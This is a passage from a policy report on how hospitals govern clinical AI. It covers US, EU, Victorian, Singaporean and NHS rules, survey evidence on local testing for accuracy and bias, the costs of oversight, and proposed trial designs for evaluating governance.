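Griffin argues that accreditors can respond to new technology faster than regulators because they can change a standard and notify every accredited organisation at once. The EU's experience supports this, since its legislators had to pass a new law to move a date. But an accreditor can relax a standard as quickly as it tightened it, and its income comes from the organisations it judges.

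### US federal and state law

The main federal duty on US hospitals that use AI comes from civil rights law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which covers nearly every hospital. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes paper scoring charts as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

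What counts as reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the federal health department, can also consider whether the hospital used the tool as its developer intended, what the developer disclosed, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. The end of the HTI-1 disclosure duty will make tools harder to evaluate, because a hospital can't easily tell whether a proprietary model uses age or sex unless the vendor tells it.

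Checking a tool for sensitive inputs can also miss the most important problem. The cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined disadvantaged Black patients without using race as an input. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a tool, but a hospital that checked only the inputs would have no reason to suspect racial bias. The hospital should also compare the tool's results between groups, as in local validation.

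The Office for Civil Rights can investigate complaints and review hospitals on its own initiative, and a hospital that refuses to correct a violation could eventually lose federal funds. But patients seldom know that software influenced their care, so they are unlikely to complain. The rule works better as a reason for hospitals to keep an AI register than as a way for injured patients to get a remedy.

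Device regulation leaves other gaps. The FDA reviews a product for the use its maker states, generally on the maker's evidence. It doesn't test the product on each hospital's patients or control how doctors use it after it goes on sale. In 2016 Congress also excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The exclusion applies only to software that doesn't analyse medical images and that lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. Many administrative tools fall outside the definition too. The law therefore relies on clinicians to check much of the software that the FDA doesn't, although experiments on automation bias show that clinicians often accept wrong advice.

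States have added narrower rules. California requires a disclaimer on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. Texas requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in diagnosis or treatment, and Illinois bans AI from providing therapy. A hospital group that works in several states may find it simplest to follow the strictest disclosure rule everywhere.

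### Victoria, Singapore and the NHS in England

| System | Who must do what | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria | Each public health service evaluates every AI tool before use and reviews it afterwards | The service's own governance body |
| Singapore | Guidelines set out responsibilities for those who develop and use AI in health care | A national regulator reviews AI that counts as a medical device; the guidelines themselves are advice |
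| NHS in England | The maker and the organisation that deploys the software each assess its clinical safety | Each organisation's clinical safety officer; the care inspectorate can ask for evidence |

The Victorian Department of Health describes its 2026 governance document as guidance, but writes that hospitals "must" complete a minimum evaluation before they introduce any AI tool. The evaluation covers the tool's value, privacy, cyber security, data use, consent, training and place in the workflow. The department doesn't prescribe a committee structure, but it wants hospitals to have access to ten kinds of expertise, including law, ethics, data analysis and the views of patients, either on the committee or through advisers.

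Its rules on data are stricter than many vendor contracts. Vendors may never sell a health service's data, and hospitals should not routinely let them train models on patient data, even if it is de-identified. Patients must give explicit consent before a commercial vendor uses their data for training beyond the approved purpose. Clinicians do not need to ask for consent to use AI every time a tool supports a decision, but they should tell the patient if the tool materially influences care or brings risks the patient would not expect.

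To help small hospitals, Victoria's standards also let a rural service share its oversight with neighbours or a larger partner, provided it approves its own costs and examines the privacy risks in its own setting. Hospitals can send completed privacy assessments to the department so that others can adapt them.

Singapore's Ministry of Health updated its guidelines in 2026 as AIHGle 2.0. *Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How* (Tan, 2026) connects the update with the move from AI that recommends to AI that acts. Tan, a senior minister of state, wants health organisations to ask what authority an agent has, what it must never do, and which decisions people must keep. He also wants them to be able to tell when something has gone wrong, reconstruct what happened, and stop the system quickly. These questions suit the agentic discharge tool better than a checklist of sensitivity and specificity. However, AIHGle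 2.0 is a set of guidelines, so it relies on hospitals to act on the answers.

In England, two clinical safety standards for health software have a basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to the software's makers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. Under DCB0160, a hospital appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in managing risk. The hospital keeps a log of hazards and writes a safety case before the software goes live, then updates both when the software changes. NHS buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover safety, data protection, security and usability.

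The standards apply to health software generally, so a hospital can't avoid them by deciding that a product isn't AI. They also give a named clinician a defined job, which many AI policies don't do. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, products that summarise consultations should also have at least Class I medical device status. Makers of Class I devices generally declare their own compliance. If the maker declares the discharge tool safe and a safety officer with many other duties accepts the documents, the tool could go live without anyone outside the maker and the hospital examining it.

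All three systems depend heavily on hospitals to check themselves. Outside inspection can improve on this only if inspectors know what to look for. Inspectors at the Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator, would need clinical and technical knowledge to notice that a hazard log omitted the risk of an AI system inventing drug doses.

### Whether binding rules help

Supporters of binding rules can point out that voluntary principles have achieved little. Mittelstadt's evidence on codes of conduct supports this point, and the OECD's figures suggest that most countries have yet to build institutions for health AI. A legal duty also helps staff argue for resources when money is short. For example, a quality manager who asks for a nurse to review 100 sepsis alerts a month is more likely to get one if the law requires monitoring.

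Law can also strengthen hospitals' position with vendors. A small hospital can't make a large EHR company disclose its training data, but a legislature can require every company that wants to sell to hospitals to do so. Hospitals with the least bargaining power therefore stand to lose most when a government removes such rules, as the United States is doing with HTI-1.

Critics reply that rules produce paperwork rather than safety, and that the burden falls hardest on small hospitals. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the AI Act, with cost and logistics among their worries. Device makers object to meeting two sets of rules for one product. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that the European Parliament favoured a single route through device law, but that the Council's preference for parallel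 requirements prevailed. MedTech Europe represents companies that would save money under a single route, but its complaint about duplication could still be right. The July 2026 law partly addresses it by letting the Commission remove overlapping requirements.

The worry about small hospitals is well founded, because assessing a tool takes nearly as much staff time at a small hospital as at a large one. If an assessment takes 60 hours, that is about five seconds per discharge at a hospital with 40,000 discharges a year, but nearly two minutes at one with 2,000. If the small hospital uses ten such tools, it needs 600 hours to assess them, about a third of one person's working year.

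Sharing the work of compliance is better than excusing small hospitals from the rules, which would leave their patients with less protection from the same software. A vendor, a national agency or a larger hospital can check the training data and the software's general hazards once. Each hospital then has to test the tool on its own patients, decide who oversees it and make sure someone can turn it off. Victoria's shared arrangements divide the work roughly this way.

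What inspectors ask for also affects whether rules produce working oversight or only paperwork. A policy on human oversight is easy to write and gives little evidence that the oversight happens. A record of last month's alert reviews, with the errors found and what staff did about them, is harder to fake. An inspector could also call the hospital at 2 a.m. and ask whoever answers to find the person who can switch off the sepsis alert.

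## What health organisations have adopted and whether it works

Most evidence on how widely hospitals govern their AI comes from surveys. The largest is the American Hospital Association (AHA) annual survey of information technology. The AHA sends it to the chief executives of US hospitals and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's IT, usually the chief information officer, fill it in.

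### What US hospitals reported in 2024

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues analysed the answers for ONC, the federal health IT office, in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025). In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their EHR, up from 66% in 2023. The table shows how many of these hospitals had tested their models on local data. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other answers.

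| Type of test | All or most models | Some or few models | "Don't know" | No models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% | About 3% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% | About 5% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% | About 3% |

Before rounding, the first two columns add up to 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for testing after launch. Very few hospitals reported testing no models, but many did not know whether they had. The share that tested at least some models for bias could therefore be between 74% and 95%. Even if the higher figure is right, the IT chiefs at a fifth of hospitals couldn't say whether anyone had tested for bias, which an up-to-date AI register would have shown.

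Huang and colleagues found a similar problem, with the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rising from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Part of this large increase is probably due to how people filled in the form, but about one hospital in six still could not name the developer.

Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 66% said a specific committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it, 60% named department leaders and 55% named a senior executive. Most (74%) named more than one body, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check a financial model. The comparison may be too generous, because respondents could select every accountable body but could not mark which one had the final say. A hospital that named four could have four layers of checking or four groups that each expect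 another to act.

Only 51% of hospitals replied in 2024, and small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to reply. The analysts gave more weight to replies from hospitals similar to those that didn't reply, but this can't correct for hospitals that didn't reply because they had little governance to report. The 66% figure is the share of hospitals that a committee covers. The number of committees is much smaller, because a group of 40 hospitals with one committee can count 40 times.

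The American Hospital Association does not check the quality of the tests either. In its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), hospitals report what share of their models they have evaluated with their own data. A hospital that ran 50 old records through a model in an afternoon would give the same answer as one that ran a six-month silent trial. The form has no question about what the tests found or whether anyone refused or changed a tool as a result.

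### Why the 2023 survey gave both 44% and 73%

An earlier analysis of the AHA's 2023 survey found much lower rates of evaluation. According to MedTech Dive, Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and only 44% for bias. Chang and colleagues calculated 80% and 73% from the same survey.

The difference almost certainly comes from what each team counted. In Chang's analysis, 63% of hospitals in 2023 had tested *all or most* of their models for accuracy and 44% had done so for bias. Huang and colleagues found 62.6% and 45%. Nong's figures nearly match these, so they evidently leave out hospitals that had tested only some or a few models. The remaining gap of a point or two in accuracy testing could easily come from how each team handled incomplete answers.

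The lower figures can mislead because they leave out hospitals that tested only some or a few of their models. Nong's team wrote that 56% of hospitals "did not report evaluating their deployed models for bias", but about half of these hospitals had done such partial testing. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025), a notice from Nong's university, also describes fewer than half of hospitals as having evaluated their tools for bias.

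The stricter count is still more useful for judging how well a hospital protects its patients. If a hospital has tested three of its 12 models, those tests don't protect a patient whose care depends on one of the other nine. However, a hospital might sensibly test its three high-risk models first, and because the survey doesn't cover risk tiers, its results would look the same as if the hospital had picked three at random.

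Under the same definition for both years, the share of hospitals testing all or most models for bias rose from 44% to 57%, while the share testing at least some barely changed. Hospitals that already did some testing seem to have extended it to more of their tools. However, Nong's team warned that excitement about AI and concern about bias may lead hospitals to overstate what they do, and part of the rise could reflect hospitals' growing awareness of which answer is expected.

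### Generative AI arrives faster than the tests

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in their EHR in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that use had reached 61% in the 2025 survey, slightly more than planned, though only 55% of hospitals responded. Including tools outside the EHR, 77% used generative AI and 81% used AI of some kind. Ambient documentation was the most common use, at 73%. About a third (34%) used AI to generate discharge summaries for patients, so products similar to the discharge tool are already widespread.

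The 2025 study puts use of predictive AI in the EHR at 57%, compared with 71% earlier, but the gap probably reflects differences in measurement rather than a steep fall in use. Richwine and colleagues counted "don't know" as non-use, while Chang's team excluded those answers. The AHA had also added separate questions about AI outside the EHR.

The 2024 study also compared hospitals' use of generative AI with how thoroughly they tested their predictive models. Of hospitals with predictive models, 46.7% tested all or most of them in all three ways (accuracy, bias and after launch), and 32.6% did none of the three for most of their models. The most thorough hospitals were not the quickest to adopt generative AI:

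| Types of test applied to all or most predictive models | Share of hospitals with predictive models | Already using generative AI in the EHR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 28% |
| One | 10% | 61% |
| Two | 11% | 55% |
| All three | 47% | 40% |

Everson and colleagues then looked only at hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year, and adjusted for size, EHR vendor and other differences. Hospitals that did all three kinds of test were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those that did only one. The researchers suggest that some careful hospitals wait for better evidence. This is plausible, but only a tenth of hospitals did exactly one kind of test, and those that did none were slow adopters too. A survey at one point in time also can't show that careful testing caused the delay.

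The EHR vendor seems to matter more. In 2024, 49% of hospitals with Epic's EHR used generative AI in it, compared with 16% of those with Oracle's. After adjustment, Epic's customers were still 22 percentage points more likely than Oracle's to use generative AI or plan to. Many hospitals apparently adopt these tools when their vendor makes them available, whether or not they have the staff to test them.

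A hospital with experience of using a sepsis score may still be unable to test a generative tool that writes text. The American Hospital Association's (AHA) 2025 form has separate questions about whether hospitals evaluate generative tools for accuracy, bias and performance after launch, but Richwine and colleagues do not report the answers. The AHA's latest form (American Hospital Association, 2026) repeats these questions and adds agentic AI to the list of tools that hospitals may be using.

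### Smaller surveys and other countries

Commercial surveys are more recent but smaller, and their sponsors often sell services to the hospitals they survey. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) covers a survey of executives from 120 US health systems by the market research firm Eliciting Insights, in which 75% of systems used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. The AHA's older figure of 81% is higher, perhaps because the AHA counts individual hospitals, many of which belong to large groups. BenefitsPRO's *Nearly 50% of health systems lack operational readiness for AI* (2026) reports that nearly eight in ten organisations surveyed by the consultancy Guidehouse had AI projects, but only slightly more than half felt ready to put AI into operation.

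Black Book, another market research firm, surveyed 182 hospital leaders in October and November 2025. Only 29% had implemented and enforced AI policies covering model inventory, history and sign-off, while 48% were still drafting them (HIT Consultant, 2025). A third described unclear ownership between IT, quality and compliance teams. The AHA's figure for hospitals with committees was 66%, so if both surveys are roughly right, many hospitals have appointed a committee before having rules for it to enforce.

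Advisory Board (2025) adds that 70% of Black Book's respondents had seen at least one AI pilot fail because of weak measures of success, poor fit with workflow, or gaps in data. A failed pilot isn't necessarily a governance failure, since one reason to run a pilot is to find out on two wards whether an alert fits the nurses' routine.

Such comparisons are harder to make for other countries. *Artificial Intelligence Use Among Health Care Professionals in the United States* describes a survey of 524 professionals in the US and UK in early 2026, and notes limited evidence on whether staff use AI within approved systems or outside their institution's governance. The European and British surveys mentioned earlier did not measure how many hospitals test their tools. Guidance also comes mostly from richer countries. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review of 25 frameworks for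 implementing clinical AI in which every corresponding author worked in a high-income country.

The US percentages are therefore a poor guide to hospitals elsewhere. An NHS hospital must appoint a clinical safety officer under rules that have no American equivalent. A clinic in a poorer country may get its AI from a charity or a phone app rather than from an EHR vendor.

### System members and independent hospitals

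The national averages also hide large differences between US hospitals. The 2024 figures below come from the analyses by Chang's and Everson's teams. Critical access hospitals are very small and mostly far from any other hospital.

| Type of hospital | Predictive AI in the EHR | Generative AI in the EHR |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 39% |
| Independent | 37% | 16% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 42% |
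| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 27% |
| Critical access | 50% | 24% |

Hospitals in larger groups were also more likely to report testing their models for accuracy and bias. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the reasons Nong's team gave for why hospitals skip these tests: cost, lack of technical capacity, no financial incentive, underestimating the harm, or believing that nobody requires them. Hospitals with high operating margins tested more, which suggests that money is a large part of the explanation.

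Black Book's survey is consistent with this. Large health systems set aside a median of 6.8% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budget for AI governance, and small hospitals 2.3%. If a small hospital's IT quality or safety budget were $500,000, its AI governance share would be $11,500, enough to buy 115 hours of staff time at $100 an hour. At 60 hours per assessment, the hospital couldn't finish reviewing two tools and would have nothing left for monitoring.

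Low adoption is not always a problem, because an independent hospital without a sepsis model loses whatever benefit the model offers but also avoids its false alarms. The greater danger is a hospital that has AI tools but no means of checking them, and generative AI may make this more common. In 2025, critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI. For generative AI, the gap was only 3 points and could have been due to chance. An AI scribe needs much less data preparation than a sepsis model, so a 20-bed hospital can start using one quickly, but it still needs someone to read a sample of the notes.

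Shared services could spread the cost. Richwine and colleagues suggest that hospitals could build capacity through the Health AI Partnership, which runs a network of health organisations working on AI practice, and that rural hospitals might also get support from the federal Rural Health Transformation Program. They do not report whether participating hospitals govern AI better.

Sharing also helps hospitals gather enough patients to test a tool on small groups, which money alone can't do. Testing the triage tool described earlier required about 250 urgent patients who used an interpreter. A hospital that sees ten such patients a year would need 25 years to reach that number, but 25 similar hospitals could reach it together in one year. The pooled result would only be an average across hospitals, so each would still need its own short silent trial.

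Many small hospitals do no testing of their own and rely on their EHR vendor's, so the vendor already acts as a kind of shared service. Everson and colleagues conclude that this gives vendors more responsibility for making sure their AI is safe. They are right, but a vendor evaluating its own product is a weak substitute for a regional team that hospitals pay and control.

### Whether oversight changes decisions

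The surveys show that many hospitals have a governance process, but not whether it changes decisions or makes patients better off. Each of those questions needs its own evidence.

Oversight has changed decisions in some cases. Michigan's committee had a sepsis model switched off, and the silent trial in Toronto exposed a file format problem before any child was affected. But hospitals are more likely to publish cases like these than reviews that found nothing or missed something, so these cases, like Duke's four examples, don't show how often oversight works.

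*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a language model at Duke that searches and summarises patients' records. Staff can save reusable tasks, but anyone who uses a personal task must review the output every time. Before a task goes to a group of about 6 to 20 users, its owner must evaluate at least 30 runs for accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety, and prepare teaching material. Use across the health system requires further approval and continuing automated checks. Only two tasks had completed that last stage, and the rest remained with individuals or small groups.

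The review process therefore seems to limit how far a task spreads. The count doesn't show whether the other tasks were unsafe, unpopular or waiting in a queue, and only the first would be a success for governance. The 30-run minimum is also a modest test, because even if all 30 runs are free of serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be nearly 10%. That may be acceptable for a dozen clinicians who check every answer, but not for thousands who trust the tool. Duke logs every run, so it can at least identify the affected users if a fault appears later.

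*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an ambient scribe called Hyperscribe. Twenty clinicians wrote marking schemes for 823 consultations, setting out what a good note of each should contain, and the researchers scored seven versions of the scribe against them. The median score rose from 84% to 95%. Nearly all of the rise came in one step, when the researchers switched to newer underlying language models. Three earlier rounds of changes to the instructions and data structure had left the median at 83% or 84%.

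This result is less favourable to governance than the overall rise suggests, but it is still useful because, without the tests, the team might have credited its own changes for the improvement. In another experiment, the team sent simpler steps to smaller models. The score held steady while costs fell by an estimated 20% to 30%, which gave the team a reason to choose the cheaper version.

Clinicians' comments also led to changes. After one clinician reported that the scribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own, the developers rewrote the instructions on who was speaking and changed the speech recognition supplier. Complaints of this kind then fell. Over three months, the share of comments that reported errors dropped from 79% to 30%. However, there were only 107 comments, and the share could also have fallen because clinicians gave up reporting errors. The study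 did not measure patient outcomes. Shah and some of the co-authors work for Canvas Medical, the scribe's vendor.

An audit can find a fault without leading anyone to fix it. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes a Stanford audit of two models meant to identify patients for conversations about their future care. One, from Epic, tended to miss more Hispanic or Latino men whose race was listed as "Other". A committee could respond by choosing the other model, lowering the threshold or asking clinicians to look out for these patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found that monitoring was easier to act on when it came with a way to correct the problem, such as replacing the model or having a second person read the scans.

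A hospital could learn a lot about its AI committee by recording how many tools the committee refused, restricted or changed each year, and why. If a committee approved all 40 proposals it received, they may all have been good, or the committee may approve everything. To find out, the hospital could ask a colleague elsewhere to write a proposal with deliberate faults, such as a sensitivity figure that leaves out the hardest cases. Hospitals can test doctors who check AI drafts in the same way.

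### Whether patients do better

The evidence is weakest here. The review of 77 frameworks found that nobody had evaluated whether any of them made AI safer. Studies of patients nearly always measure the effect of an AI tool, not the effect of the governance around it.

A programme at University of Wisconsin Health shows how easily the two can be confused. Before launching a model that identifies hospital patients at risk of opioid addiction, researchers tested it on outside data and compared its performance across racial groups. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* reports a later study of more than 51,000 inpatients, in which the odds of readmission within 30 days were 47% lower with the tool, at a cost of about $6,801 per readmission avoided.

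The study compared periods before and after the launch, so other changes over time could have contributed to the improvement, and readmission was not its main outcome. Even if the tool caused the whole improvement, an unvalidated version might have done just as well. To show that validation helped, researchers would need to compare patients in hospitals that validated the tool with patients in hospitals that used it without validating it.

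Better processes do not guarantee better outcomes. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* found that a tool that helps doctors read brain scans was associated with significantly faster treatment steps but no measurable improvement in patient outcomes. A governance committee that checked only whether the tool saved time would have judged it a success. The study had no control group, so a small benefit to patients is possible.

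The same caution applies to the discharge tool. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a trial showing that AI summaries save time does not show that they preserve clinical meaning or keep later care safe. To find out, a hospital would have to measure what the summaries leave out and what happens to patients after they go home.

### What oversight costs

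Shah and colleagues give unusually detailed costs. The clinicians spent 919 hours over five months on the marking schemes, about half of one person's working year. At the researchers' implied rate of $100 an hour, that time cost about $92,000. Computing cost another $25,300 for all seven versions.

Most of the clinicians' time was needed only once. With the marking schemes in place, testing another version costs about $3,600 in computing. A hospital could not keep sparing clinicians for 919 hours for every scribe it considered, so it makes more sense to do the work once for many hospitals. If 50 hospitals shared the $92,000, each would pay $1,840, though they would still have to check that the schemes suited their own notes.

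Delay also causes harm, which doesn't appear in any budget. Suppose a hospital receives ten proposals for AI tools. Eight of the tools would each prevent one serious harm a month, and the other two would cause harm. If a review takes six months and correctly rejects the two bad tools, 48 serious harms will occur during the review that the eight good tools would have prevented.

Whether the review does more good than harm depends on what would happen without it. If nobody would notice the two bad tools for three years, the review is worthwhile as long as each tool would cause more than about two-thirds of a harm a month. If good monitoring would catch them within six months, each would have to cause more than four harms a month. Strong monitoring therefore makes a long review before launch less valuable, at least for tools whose errors staff can detect quickly. If a tool's errors might kill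 someone before the first monthly report, the hospital should still do most of the checking before launch.

### How to test governance itself

Hussein and colleagues recommended randomised trials of governance frameworks. Unlike drug trials, these would have to randomise whole organisations rather than individual patients, because a governance committee's decisions affect all of an organisation's patients. Researchers can easily randomise patients when they test a decision-support tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) mentions doing this by whether a patient's record number is odd or even.

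Doctors who treat patients in both arms of a trial can also carry what they learn in one arm into the other. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) recommends two trial designs for surgical AI that reduce this problem. A *cluster-randomised* trial assigns entire groups, such as hospitals, to one arm or the other. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, all hospitals start without the intervention and adopt it in random order, so researchers can compare each hospital with its own past and with those still waiting.

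A stepped-wedge trial would suit governance because every hospital eventually gets the measures being tested. All the hospitals might start with the same discharge tool and basic safeguards, including a doctor's signature and a way to switch the tool off. Each hospital would then add four measures together on a randomly assigned date: a named owner, a monthly review of 100 drafts, tests before each update, and the authority to restrict the tool. Hospitals that share a committee should switch on the same date, or the committee will apply what it learns at one to the others.

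The trial should measure errors in discharge letters rather than count incident reports, which would probably rise in hospitals with better governance because staff there would know how to report. Independent reviewers should read a random sample of letters without knowing which hospitals had adopted the package. The sample should include letters written without AI. Otherwise, a hospital that paused the tool would appear to have no errors, even if its tired doctors were making more mistakes writing the letters themselves.

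Such a trial would be large but possible. Suppose 5% of letters contain a medication error that matters, and the package reduces this to 3%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,500 letters per group if letters were independent, but letters from the same hospital resemble each other. If 1% of the variation in errors lies between hospitals and reviewers read 200 letters from each, a two-group trial needs about 4,500 letters per group, or 46 hospitals in total. A stepped-wedge design might need fewer hospitals, depending on how many times reviewers sample each one.

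Reading all 9,200 letters would take 2,300 hours at 15 minutes each and cost $230,000 at $100 an hour. No single hospital could run this trial, but a national health service or a large US hospital group could. The result would apply to the package, tool and kind of hospital tested. It would not show whether the same package makes a sepsis alert safer, and detecting a reduction in deaths would require many more patients.
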